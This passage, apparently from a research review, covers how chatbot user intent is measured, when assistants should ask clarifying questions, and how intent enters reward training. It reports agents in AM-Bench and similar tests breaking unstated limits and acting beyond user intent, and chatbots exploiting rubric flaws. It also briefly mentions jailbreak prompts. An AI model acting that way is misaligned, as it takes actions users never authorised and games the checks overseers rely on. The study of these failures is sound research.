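The share of work messages fell by 20 percentage points while their number more than tripled. A developer who saw only the percentages might wrongly conclude that people were using ChatGPT less for work. *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds*, an article in the trade magazine Campaign Asia, mistakenly reported that non-work messages were up 53% in a year. That figure was their share at the start of the year, and their number grew about eightfold.

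Chatterji and colleagues found that the work share fell mainly because existing users changed what they did, not because new users arrived with different habits. But their data left out business accounts. If someone moved their work messages to an employer's business plan, their consumer account would look more personal even though their overall use hadn't changed. The study can't show how often this happened.

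The work share of consumer messages kept falling after the study ended. According to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), OpenAI's data from 100,000 conversations showed a steady decline from July 2024 to December 2025. OpenAI reported that the balance between work and non-work messages followed past trends in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI warns that its *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, probably underrepresents business and technical uses because it excludes enterprise accounts and the coding tool Codex. The dataset also includes a subscription called Go, which the 2025 study did not list, so the two datasets may not cover the same accounts.

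Chatterji and colleagues also divided messages into *asking*, for information or advice (49%), *doing*, where the user wants ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task (40%), and *expressing*, where the user wants neither (11%). Doing made up about 56% of work messages, so a falling work share can lower the overall doing share even if people keep asking for the same things in each setting. Suppose doing always makes up 56% of work messages and 34% of the rest (the second figure is invented). As the work share falls from 47% to 27%, the overall doing share drops from 44% to 40%. Reporting work and personal messages separately avoids this confusion.

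OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) describes a shift towards getting ChatGPT to carry out tasks ("doing"). Its main figure is that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it. This compares two settings, so it doesn't show that doing has become more common over time. In the 2025 study, asking was growing faster than doing.

The same report has better evidence that requests for images and other media became more common. They reached 7.8% of messages after OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026. The model probably encouraged people to ask for more images, but it may not explain all of the increase, because the share had been rising since the start of the year.

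Comparing different companies' figures is even harder. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about programming, while an earlier study had found 33% for Claude. They attribute the gap partly to different users. The Claude figure also covered only work-related conversations, which would raise the programming share even if both chatbots had the same users.

### When the categories stop fitting

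A change in the tool can make old categories less useful even if its users stay the same. In *Rethinking Search Intent*, Lichtenegger, Urman and Hannák (2025) asked 82 people to look through their histories and describe their last three search engine sessions and their last three chatbot sessions. The researchers then tried to fit the 246 sessions of each kind into Broder's classes.

Informational sessions dominated on both search engines and chatbots, but almost none of the chatbot sessions were navigational. The same people supplied both sets of sessions, so they still wanted to reach particular sites and were probably using search engines for that. Some chatbot sessions fitted none of the classes because the user wanted the chatbot to carry out a task. Others were partly informational and partly transactional.

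Lichtenegger and colleagues propose dividing the informational class into knowledge-oriented requests, for facts or news, and solution-oriented ones, for advice or help with a problem. They would merge the other two classes into a resource-oriented one that covers websites, tools, services and actions. The split is promising because the two kinds of request often need different replies. The merger is less convincing because it groups people who need a link to an airline's website with people who need the chatbot to change their booking. These results are preliminary, and the paper gives no percentages and no measure of agreement between annotators.

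Categories can become a poor fit without the "other" category growing. Broder counted leftover queries as informational. If a developer applied that rule to chatbot messages, requests to shorten an email would count as informational, and an increase in them would look like growing interest in information.

### When an AI agent writes the query

Search engines now receive many queries written by chatbots rather than people. To answer a user's question, a chatbot may search, read the results and search again. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The share of replies that involved a web search grew over time on all four chatbots.

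About 80% of users' messages had more than 20 words, while almost all the chatbots' search queries had fewer than 10 to 15. In the first round of searching, about 30% of the words in the queries came from the user's latest message and 80% from the conversation history (some words appeared in both). The search engine therefore receives only a summary of the conversation.

It is harder to infer a user's intent from a search log when a chatbot writes the queries. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to postpone a trip to Lisbon, and it searches for airport strikes and then for the weather forecast. An annotator who saw only those queries would label these intermediate steps as requests for facts and miss that the user wanted advice.

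Details in the query can be misleading too. Amani and colleagues found that queries became more specific with each round of searching, as the chatbots added dates, places and names. Human searchers often leave these out. Sappelli's participants, for example, left out words about time. A date in a chatbot's query may come from a page the chatbot has just read, so it isn't good evidence that the user cares about that date.

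Agents can also distort each intent's share of a query log. Claude wrote an average of 1.8 queries per message that led to a search, and Grok wrote 4.55. Suppose 10% of the needs that reach a search engine come through an agent that writes 4.55 queries for each, and the rest come from people who type one query. The agent would then produce about a third of the queries in the log, because each of its users' needs would be counted 4.55 times instead of once.

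The model and its instructions also affect how often a chatbot searches the web. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Giving OpenAI's o4-mini the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat cut its searches from 634 to 478. A company could therefore change the mix of queries in a search log by updating its chatbot, even if users kept asking for the same things.

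Jansen's team tried to remove automated queries from the Dogpile log because they wanted to study people. Doing the same today would throw out the needs of everyone who searches through a chatbot. A chatbot developer can label the user's message and record the agent's search queries as steps in answering it. A search company that doesn't have the message could at least report queries from people and agents separately, and count a burst of related queries from one agent as a single need.

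### A maintenance routine

Developers can start by tracking the share of requests in the "other" category. If it is normally 8%, a random sample of 1,000 requests will usually give between about 6% and 10%, so a single reading of 9% is weak evidence of a change. If the share stays high, someone should read those requests to look for missing intents. A sample from the largest category is also worth reading, because requests that fit nowhere else may be hidden there. That category may also have become too broad to be useful, as happened when Cambazoglu's team applied Rose and Levinson's categories to questions.

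Each set of labels needs a version number that changes whenever the definitions change. The record should also include the classifier's instructions, the model used, how much of each conversation it received, and which accounts were in the sample. Changing any of these can alter each category's share even when the category names stay the same.

It helps to record the reason for every split or merger, including how often annotators confuse the categories and whether those categories need different replies. Splits are easier to manage if the new categories fit entirely inside the old one, because their combined share then continues the old line on the chart. The knowledge-oriented and solution-oriented classes could be added together if they covered exactly the same messages as the old informational class. The resource-oriented class can't continue the old navigational and transactional totals,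 because it also includes actions that Broder's classes didn't cover. In cases like this, the developer has to relabel old messages under the new definitions or mark a break in the chart.

Relabelling is possible only while the old messages still exist. Users delete conversations, and researchers may have promised to delete them too, as Amani and colleagues did. A public collection such as WildChat can serve as a permanent sample, but its users may differ from the developer's own. The developer could also keep a private sample and replace part of it each year, running the old and new classifiers on the same messages before any are deleted.

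## Deciding whether a chatbot should answer, cover several readings or ask

A wrong guess about what the user meant is harder to skip in a chatbot's reply than in a list of links. The chatbot can cover several readings of the request, as a search engine does when it diversifies its results, but then everyone has more to read. It can also ask which reading is right, but that delays everyone, including people whose request it would have interpreted correctly without asking.

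### Comparing the three options

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of people who paste in a cover letter and write "can you check this?" want their spelling corrected, and 40% want to know whether the letter is persuasive. A reply aimed at one group is worth 1.0 to that group and 0.1 to the other. A reply that does both is worth 0.75 to everyone. If the chatbot first asks which they want, everyone gets a reply worth 1.0 but loses 0.2 in time and effort, which leaves 0.8.

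Correcting the spelling without asking is then worth 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64 on average. The best option changes as one intent becomes more likely:

| Share who want corrections | Guess corrections | Cover both | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Guessing becomes better than asking at about 78%. This follows from the earlier formula for the most that intent labels can add to a reply, because a successful question gives the chatbot the same information as a perfect label. At 60%, knowing the intent raises the average from 0.75 to 1.0, a gain of 0.25, which is more than the 0.2 lost by asking. At 90%, the gain is only 0.09.

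The threshold depends on how annoying the question is and how much harm a wrong guess does:

| Cost of asking | Best option at 60% | Guess above this share if a wrong guess is worth 0.1 | Guess above this share if a wrong guess is worth −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Ask | 89% | 97% |
| 0.2 | Ask | 78% | 93% |
| 0.3 | Cover both | 72% | 92% |

Covering becomes less attractive as the number of readings grows, because each one makes the reply longer. Asking becomes less attractive if the user's answer might not help. Suppose the chatbot covers both readings when that happens. If asking carries a penalty of 0.2, the user's answer has to help at least 80% of the time for asking to beat covering both from the start.

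A wrong guess is also less serious if the user can easily correct it. Suppose someone can write "I meant the argument, not the spelling" and get the right reply, and the extra effort lowers the value of that reply from 1 to 0.7. A guess with a 60% chance of being right is then worth 0.88 on average, which is better than asking, because a question makes every user do extra work and a correction is needed only when the chatbot misreads someone. This works only if those users notice the mistake and bother to point it out.

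### What search researchers found

In *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations*, Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues (2019) measured how much asking the user a clarifying question could improve search results. They took 198 queries from TREC's diversification tests, with 762 possible aims among them. Crowd workers looked at search results and suggestions for each query and wrote questions that might distinguish between the aims. Other workers then answered each question while pretending to have one of the aims. The resulting dataset, Qulac, has 2,639 questions and more than 10,000 answers.

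The researchers added each question and answer to the original query, searched again, and checked whether the results suited that aim. With the best available question, the share of searches with a relevant first result rose from 19% to 50%. The 50% figure is an upper limit, because they chose the best question after seeing how much its answer improved the results. Good questions helped ambiguous queries more than underspecified ones, and shorter queries somewhat more than longer ones.

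A follow-up challenge, ClariQ, also tested whether a system could tell when to ask. *ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) describes its design, and *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2021) reports results on a larger set of 298 topics. The table shows how often the first result was relevant. The Qulac column comes from a broader test than the 50% figure, one that used conversations containing earlier questions.

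| Question asked | Qulac | ClariQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 23% |
| Worst available | 15% | 0% |
| Chosen by the best model | 27% | 25% |
| Best available | 38% | 43% |

The Qulac model achieved about 40% of the possible improvement. It improved the results for 45% of the aims but worsened them for 19%. On ClariQ, the models barely helped, and none of the six did better than asking no question when measured by how high the first relevant result ranked. They had done much better on the development data (0.38 against 0.30 on that measure), so their skill at choosing questions didn't carry over to new topics.

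Current chatbots would avoid some of these failures. For the query "dog heat", the Qulac system asked if the user wanted to know how to care for a dog in hot weather. The user said no, they wanted to know what happens when a dog gets too hot. The results got worse, probably because the search method relied on matching words and the relevant pages used different ones. A current chatbot would understand that answer, but it could still ask a useless question, as the system did when it asked someone looking for Alexian Brothers hospitals about a schedule of classes.

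Aliannejadi and colleagues also warn against turning a conversation into a guessing game. In their example, someone types "Zurich zoo", and the system asks if they want the opening hours, then if they want to know how many elephants the zoo has. The second guess is right, but an open question such as "What would you like to know about the zoo?" would have been more natural.

Two annotators agreed well on how much each ClariQ request needed clarification (kappa = 0.78), but their scores may not suit chatbots. They gave "What is von Willebrand Disease?" a 3 on a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 means highly ambiguous, but a chatbot can explain the disease and let the user follow up. The retrieval tests also don't measure the burden on users of answering a clarifying question, so they can show that a question improves the results but not that it was worth asking.

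### Training chatbots to ask

The usual way of collecting preferences discourages clarifying questions. When annotators compare a complete answer with a question, those whose reading the answer fits have little reason to choose the question. If they are the majority, the reward model learns to score the guess higher, as it did with the itinerary for "San Francisco". But if annotators could answer the question and see the next reply, the question could lead to a good reply for everyone.

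Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, trained models on that later outcome. They used questions that people had typed into Google, many of which had several acceptable answers depending on the reading. The procedure had four steps:

1. The model proposes several clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. For each acceptable answer, a simulated user who wants that answer responds to each clarifying question.
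3. The model gives its final answer to each simulated user.
4. The training data favour whichever first reply led to the right answer for the largest share of users, with ties going to the direct answer.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. The F1 score, out of 100, measures how well the model's answers matched the ones users expected.

| Training | Model replies per request | Score |
|---|---|---|
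| Answers directly | 1 | 24.8 |
| Always asks, before preference training | 2 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, trained with an ordinary reward model | 2 | 30.9 |
| Always asks, trained on the outcome | 2 | 36.5 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on the outcome | 1.57 | 29.1 |

Training with the ordinary reward model, which judged each question without seeing what followed, slightly lowered the score, while training on the outcome raised it by 5 points. Zhang and colleagues also let the direct-answer model give as many answers as the request had, a crude way of covering every reading, but that scored only 24.7.

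The improvement may be smaller with real users. Asking also raised scores on unambiguous questions, from 31.2 to 42.9, even though there was no second reading to rule out. The researchers removed any response that stated the answer outright, but the simulated users knew the answer they were supposed to want, so their responses could still contain hints that someone who needs the answer couldn't give.

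Learning when to ask a clarifying question was harder than learning what to ask. In a test, Llama 2's choices between asking and answering matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. The model was somewhat better at avoiding questions when its direct answer was already right.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, looked further ahead. After each candidate reply, a simulated user with a hidden goal continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward is the average, over several such continuations, of

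task success + rating of the interaction − penalty for length

In one example, the user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model wrote complete code, but removed common words such as "the" without checking whether the user wanted that. A judge scoring single replies rated this code above a reply that asked about the user's requirements. The multi-turn reward was higher for the questions, because they led to code that passed every test. The original model's final code was still wrong after the simulated user corrected the first version, so a wrong guess can be harder to repair than it looks.

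Wu and colleagues then had 201 crowd workers write documents with one of three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Compared with the original model, the trained version raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. Workers using a version that was only instructed to ask questions took about 6% longer than those using the original, and one complained that it kept asking the same questions. Everyone had to continue for at least eight turns, though, so an extra question was less of a burden to them than it would be to someone who wanted a quick answer.

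The trained model also asked too often. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on about 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on about 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. If 20% of requests were ambiguous, the training would add roughly 73 useful questions and 145 needless ones per 1,000 requests. With the values from the cover letter example, a useful question gains 0.16 over guessing and a needless one loses 0.2. The training would do more harm than good unless at least 38% of requests were ambiguous.

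### How often current models ask

The models in those two studies are now old, but newer ones still tend to answer first. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often recognise an ambiguous question when told to look for ambiguity, yet overwhelmingly answer it directly in ordinary use. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask. The documents make an answer easier to produce, but it may not be the one the user wanted.

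Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested three research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports. The team first studied how three junior researchers revised their requests after reading an agent's answer. In 176 cases, the final request contained information missing from the first one, most often limits on scope (45%), precise terms (37%) or preferences about the answer (33%). The team then removed the same kinds of detail from existing test questions.

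Removing scope or technical terms clearly made the reports worse at meeting the original need, while removing preferences usually mattered less. The citations still supported the reports' claims about as well as before, so checking the sources would not reveal that a report covered the wrong country or period.

In most runs, the agents gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued, and seldom asked. Reports with a stated assumption often lost more quality than reports without one. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice only the more serious gaps, which would make these reports worse whatever the agent did. The test also had no user who could correct the assumption.

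Models differ in how often they ask for clarification, and asking more isn't necessarily better. *LHAW* (2026) used a model to judge agents' questions on long tasks. In runs where the agent asked something, GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38%, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. The most common fault was packing several questions into one. *CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to ask when the answer is valuable. Agents trained this way asked questions on 85.6% of vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and answering on 84% of all instructions. Other methods with similar asking rates differed substantially in how often they chose correctly, so developers need to measure both how often an agent asks and how often it makes the right choice.

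Models may also behave differently in everyday products than in tests. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that on complex tasks the coding agent Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. This suggests that it does ask, but people may not interrupt every time they should.

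### When a wrong guess leads to an action

An agent that misunderstands "clean up this folder" may delete files instead of sorting them. It can rarely cover both readings, because it can't delete a file and also keep it. It therefore has to guess or ask, and a wrong guess may be difficult or impossible to undo.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of models and agent software on 48 tasks, such as setting file permissions or producing a sales report. Each task had a complete version and six versions with something vague or missing, for a total of 20,160 runs. Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate what answers would have achieved, the researchers took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with the average result for the complete version of the task.

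| Information missing | Finished the task | Finished it within the rules | Estimate if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Limits on what the agent may do | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents finished as many tasks when the limits weren't stated as when they were, but every run they finished without stated limits broke at least one limit. Agents appear to have asked in roughly 30% of the runs with no goal but only about 4% of those with no stated limits. They seem to have asked mainly when they couldn't continue, but the worst mistakes happened when nothing stopped them.

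The 0% is partly due to the test's design, since agents were judged by rules they had never seen. An agent couldn't ask about every rule that might exist, but it could ask before taking a risky step the user hadn't mentioned, such as opening a file of passwords. Huang and colleagues recommend that agent software make it easy for agents to ask about a specific gap before taking any action that depends on it.

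Other tests had similar results. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave coding agents vague instructions for managing software systems and found that they consistently acted on the wrong target or went beyond what the user intended. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), the best system succeeded on 48.6% of 516 tasks in which an agent must clarify a request, report that it is impossible or get approval.

If a wrong guess scores −2 and asking a question subtracts 0.2, an agent should ask unless it is at least 93% sure. Few steps in a task carry that much risk. An agent could read files and prepare changes based on its best guess, then ask once before it sends, deletes or pays for anything.

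### When asking is a mistake

People may like a chatbot's clarifying questions even when the final reply is hardly any better. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants who answered such questions felt better understood and more satisfied, and saw less need to double-check the reply. They rated its usefulness at 5.6 on average, compared with 5.4 without questions, not a significant difference. Their trust in the assistant and the mental effort of judging the reply did not differ significantly either. Clarifying questions may therefore make people less careful with a reply that still contains mistakes.

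Extra questions soon become less useful. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) told agents that write database queries to ask a fixed number of questions. When the target was two, most of the questions were about real ambiguities. When it was ten, the agents asked an average of 4.8 questions about real ambiguities, 2.9 about unimportant details and 1.8 that the user couldn't answer. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions.

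Some users can't answer a clarifying question because they don't yet know what they want. The workers who answered Qulac's questions had a written description of their aim, which someone exploring an unfamiliar subject lacks. Asking a beginner which population or statistical method they have in mind may only confuse them. A short overview or two contrasting examples would give them something to react to, so covering several readings can be better than asking, even when a question would take little time.

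Context can also show what the user wants. A user who has spent ten messages correcting a letter's spelling probably wants the next letter corrected too. An agent can often find a missing file name by looking in the folder. Wen and colleagues argue that research agents should distinguish missing information they can find by searching from information only the user can provide. Every needless question also collects information, and *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) warns that follow-up questions may lead people to disclose sensitive details unintentionally.

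*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that human partners in a shared task rarely questioned an unclear reference, such as which object "that" meant. They acted on a presumption, and some of the misunderstandings caused trouble later. A chatbot can also act on a presumption, but more safely if it says how it read the request: "I've only corrected the spelling. Tell me if you'd like comments on the argument too." The note is short, and the user can ignore it if the guess was right. For a report that takes half an hour to produce, the agent should state its reading before it starts, so that a misreading doesn't waste that time.

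## Training a model on inferred intent

A chatbot that answers without asking has to settle on some reading of the request, and its training largely determines which one. Developers can bring intent into that training in several places:

| Where intent enters | What developers train | What the chatbot needs at run time | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of training examples | One chatbot, on chosen proportions of each intent | Nothing extra | The mix teaches the wrong odds for unclear requests |
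| Label or description in the input | One chatbot that reads the intent along with the request | An intent, from the user, a classifier or the chatbot itself | The intent is wrong, or the chatbot ignores it |
| Reward model or rubric | A scorer, r(q, y, i), and then a chatbot | Nothing extra | The scorer ignores the intent or rewards the wrong qualities |
| Routing | A classifier and several specialised models | The classifier and all the models | A request goes to a model that can't serve it |
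| Simulated users | A simulator with an assigned intent, and then a chatbot that talks to it | Nothing extra | Real users behave differently |

Changing the mix of examples is the simplest option, but it skews how the model interprets unclear requests. Suppose 5% of logged requests ask for advice and a developer raises their share of the training set to 25%. This multiplies the odds that a request asks for advice by about 6.3. A model that learned the new proportions exactly would treat an unclear request with a 10% chance of asking for advice as if the chance were 41%. It is safer to add only examples whose wording makes the intent obvious, and to leave unclear requests in their natural proportions.

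Routing lets each model specialise, but a request for a funny poem about a bug in the user's code may need the skills of two models. A router's mistake is also harder to correct than a wrong label given to a single chatbot. The chatbot can still disregard the label after reading the request, but the model the router chose may lack the necessary skill.

### What pooled preferences hide

Suppose 60% of the people who send a request have intent A and 40% have intent B (invented figures). Given a short reply and a long one, people with intent A choose the short one 90% of the time, and people with intent B choose it 20% of the time. Overall, the short reply wins 62% of comparisons (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2), which matches neither group's rate. A reward model that doesn't receive the intent scores the short reply 0.49 higher, or ln(0.62/0.38). A model that receives the intent would score the short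 reply 2.20 higher for A and the long reply 1.39 higher for B.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model. In the paper's example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Richer students benefit slightly, but poorer ones may never learn how they could afford college.

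Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary preference training ranks replies by their *Borda count*, a score from voting theory that here is the average probability that a reply beats another one. This score ignores how much people gain from a reply. It still gives the same ranking as the average benefit in some cases, such as when the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every reply. But no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, so developers have to record the context or ask people how much better one reply is than another.

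The same paper tested the problem on a public dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful reply in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then checked which replies the models preferred for jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

| Training data | Preferred the harmful reply to a jailbreak | Picked the more helpful reply in ordinary use |
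|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row predicted a range of possible scores for each reply, and the researchers judged replies by the low end of that range. This roughly halved the jailbreak rate without any record of which instructions the annotators had followed.

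Score ranges can also show that some context is missing. In a similar model, the conversation text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were pooled. A chatbot developer could calculate this figure for each type of request to find where unrecorded intents matter most.

### The likeliest intent or the average

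Once a reward model can score a reply for each intent, the developer has to decide what the chatbot should maximise. One option is the score under the single likeliest intent:

r(q, y, i*), where i* is the intent with the highest P(i|q)

Another is the average score over all the intents:

Σᵢ P(i|q) · r(q, y, i)

In the example above, both objectives favour the short reply. They can disagree if the minority has a stronger preference, as the table shows for a case in which people with intent B choose the short reply only 2% of the time:

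| How often B chooses the short reply | Its share of pooled comparisons | Its lead for B | Its lead under the likeliest intent | Its average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62% | −1.39 | 2.20 | 0.76 |
| 2% | 55% | −3.89 | 2.20 | −0.24 |

At 2%, the long reply has the higher average, although the short one still wins most pooled comparisons. Like standard reward models, this calculation treats a more consistent choice as a stronger preference, but people can consistently choose a reply that is only slightly better.

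Maximising the score for the likeliest intent needs only one label per request. It works well if that intent is almost certain or if a wrong guess does little harm. The average is better for requests that are really divided, but it depends on good estimates of P(i|q). Pitis and colleagues, who also define a reply's value as this average, derived a limit on how far the estimated lead of one reply over another can be from the true one:

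error ≤ Σᵢ P(i|q) · |error in the lead for i| + Σᵢ |estimated lead for i| · |error in P(i|q)|

The first sum covers mistakes in judging replies when the intent is known, and the second covers mistakes in guessing the intent. Suppose a developer knows both groups' preferences exactly but thinks that 80% of users have intent A, when the true share is 60%. The developer would then calculate the short reply's average lead as 1.48 instead of 0.76. If the short reply had the same lead in both groups, the wrong share would not affect the average. It therefore makes sense to focus mainly on estimating probabilities for requests where different intents call for opposite replies.

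### How wrong labels erase a minority's preference

A developer who trains on each intent's comparisons separately needs accurate labels. If a classifier mislabels 30% of requests at random, it labels 46 of every 100 requests as B, of which 28 are B and 18 are A. The short reply wins 47% of the comparisons for these 46 requests, since (28 × 0.2 + 18 × 0.9) / 46 = 0.47. The true figure for B is 20%, so the errors make a strong preference for the long reply look like a near tie. The figure for A changes less, from 90% to 74%, because there are fewer B requests to mislabel as A.

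If a third of the labels were wrong, B's preference would disappear, and with more errors the data labelled B would favour the short reply. Collecting more data of the same quality wouldn't help. Assuming that errors are random is also fairly optimistic, because annotators and models often share mistaken ideas about what people want.

The 47% is sometimes the right figure to train on. If the same classifier supplies the label at run time, 39% of the users it labels B will really have intent A, so the chatbot should hedge. But some users say they have intent B, and a chatbot trained on these labels would have almost no preference between the two replies for them either. A developer who has checked some of the labels against users' own answers can estimate the error rate and use it to work back from 47% and 74% to 20% and 90%.

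### Reward models that ignore the intent

A reward model can also fail to use the right intent even when it is given. Pitis and colleagues tested for this with requests that each come with two replies and two contexts, where the better reply depends on the context. One request is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class needs the reply about vitamins and history, while a student preparing for a business competition needs the one about sales.

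Without a description of the student's situation, every model scored about 50%, the same as guessing. With it, GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly 75% of the time and Llama 3 70B Instruct 81%. Fine-tuning on similar examples raised a much smaller reward model's score from 75% to 96%. These models are old, and GPT-4 had written the examples to be easy to judge once the context was known.

The researchers also told the models that they wanted bad examples and that poor replies should get higher ratings. On real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies, the small reward model still agreed with the votes 65% of the time. Fine-tuning lowered this to 52%, but a model that followed the instruction would have agreed much less than half the time.

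Inferring the context seems to be harder than using it. When GPT-4 inferred a context from the request and the two replies, the fine-tuned model's agreement with Chatbot Arena votes rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 was also shown which reply the person had chosen, agreement reached 90.9%. That context partly gave away the answer, so no chatbot could expect the same result in use, but the comparison shows how little the context helped when GPT-4 inferred it without seeing the choice.

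Past choices can supply some of the missing context. GPT-4 labelled comparisons on behalf of five invented users, then inferred each user's profile from some of those choices. The fine-tuned model's agreement with the invented users rose from 53% with no profile to 64% with a profile inferred from two choices and 76% with one inferred from 32. With the true profiles, agreement was 80%. Real people's choices are probably less consistent than those of users that one model invented and simulated.

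Other methods don't use a written profile. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a model can infer a new person's reward function from a few example choices. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) represents the user as a set of numbers inferred from their choices, and gives those numbers less weight when the evidence is uncertain. These methods learn what someone usually likes, which may not be what they want now. For example, a person who has chosen short replies for months may need a long one when comparing mortgages.

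A reward model can also compare the reply with the request. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) measures how well a reply matches the intention of the prompt by trying to predict the prompt from the reply. Using this measure in training improved the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reward model by 3.6%. The measure should help the model give lower scores to polished replies that answer the wrong question. It should not help the model choose between an itinerary and a weather forecast when the request is just "San Francisco", because both replies fit.

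### Rubrics that depend on the conversation

A *rubric* is a list of criteria with weights, and a judge, usually another language model, scores the reply on each one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reward as

r(q, y) = Σₖ wₖ · s(cₖ, q, y)

where s is the score for criterion cₖ and wₖ is its weight. Intent can change the criteria, the weights or both. Suppose someone writes that they have missed a flight. One reply scores 0.9 for practical help and 0.2 for sympathy, while another scores 0.3 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 for help and 0.2 for sympathy, the practical reply wins by 0.76 to 0.42. If the person is in tears and the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, the sympathetic reply wins by 0.72 to 0.41.

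*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to write the rubric's criteria and choose their weights based on the conversation so far. The basic reward is higher when the rubric gives a better score to the reply people preferred. The paper points out that this isn't enough, because a rubric can score the preferred reply higher with weights that don't reflect why it was good. For instance, a rubric that rewarded length would often favor the reply people preferred, but it would also teach the chatbot to pad its replies.

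A developer who writes one rubric per request commits to one interpretation of that request. The survey warns that chatbots can learn to exploit a single rubric's flaws, and describes sampling several rubrics per request as an alternative. If each sampled rubric corresponds to a plausible intent, averaging their scores approximates averaging over P(i|q). Rubrics can also reward a chatbot for asking for missing details, as in *When and What to Ask* (2026).

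### Writing the intent down before answering

A chatbot can also describe a user's intent in its own words instead of fitting every request into a category. In *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering*, Amirizaniani, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained six models to reason about a question, list the user's possible intents, reason again and then answer. The questions came with personal accounts. For example, someone asking whether to quit their job said they had been there for four years and were constantly exhausted. A judge model scored only the final answer, using a rubric for that user, so the researchers didn't need training data labeled with the correct intents.

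The reward also fell if the answer resembled, or scored lower than, one that the original model had written without considering intent. On average, the trained models scored about 7.5% higher than the strongest alternative, which was usually fine-tuning on each model's own best answers. The same judge model supplied the training reward and the final scores, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly.

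Amirizaniani and colleagues then tested the trained models with their inferred intents replaced or removed. On art and entertainment questions, one model scored 0.41 with its own inferred intent, 0.20 with an intent from another question in the same category, and 0.07 with none. They conclude that the inferred intents capture what users wanted. But the same model had scored 0.29 without any intent before this training, so much of the drop to 0.07 probably comes from removing a step it had learned to depend on. The test shows that the written intent influences the answer, but nobody asked the users whether that intent was right. Training a second model on shuffled intents would be a better control.

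Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, did reward the intent itself, though for safety classifiers and not for chatbots. A safety classifier decides if a request is harmful, which often depends on the aim behind a fictional story or an alarming word. Annotators described the intent behind 1,275 difficult prompts in a sentence each and marked them as safe or harmful. The table shows average F1 on five other test sets for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

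| Training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.749 |
| Imitating the annotators' intents and labels | 0.792 |
| The same, then learning to reject wrong intents | 0.812 |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards correct labels | 0.818 |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards correct labels and intents | 0.836 |

Both reinforcement learning versions had to write down an intent before choosing a label, so comparing the last two rows nearly isolates the value of inferring the intent correctly. The version with the intent reward was also rewarded for intents of a suitable length, which may explain part of the difference. The figure of 0.812 overstates the typical result, because the researchers repeated that step with ten sets of rejected intents and the average was 0.795.

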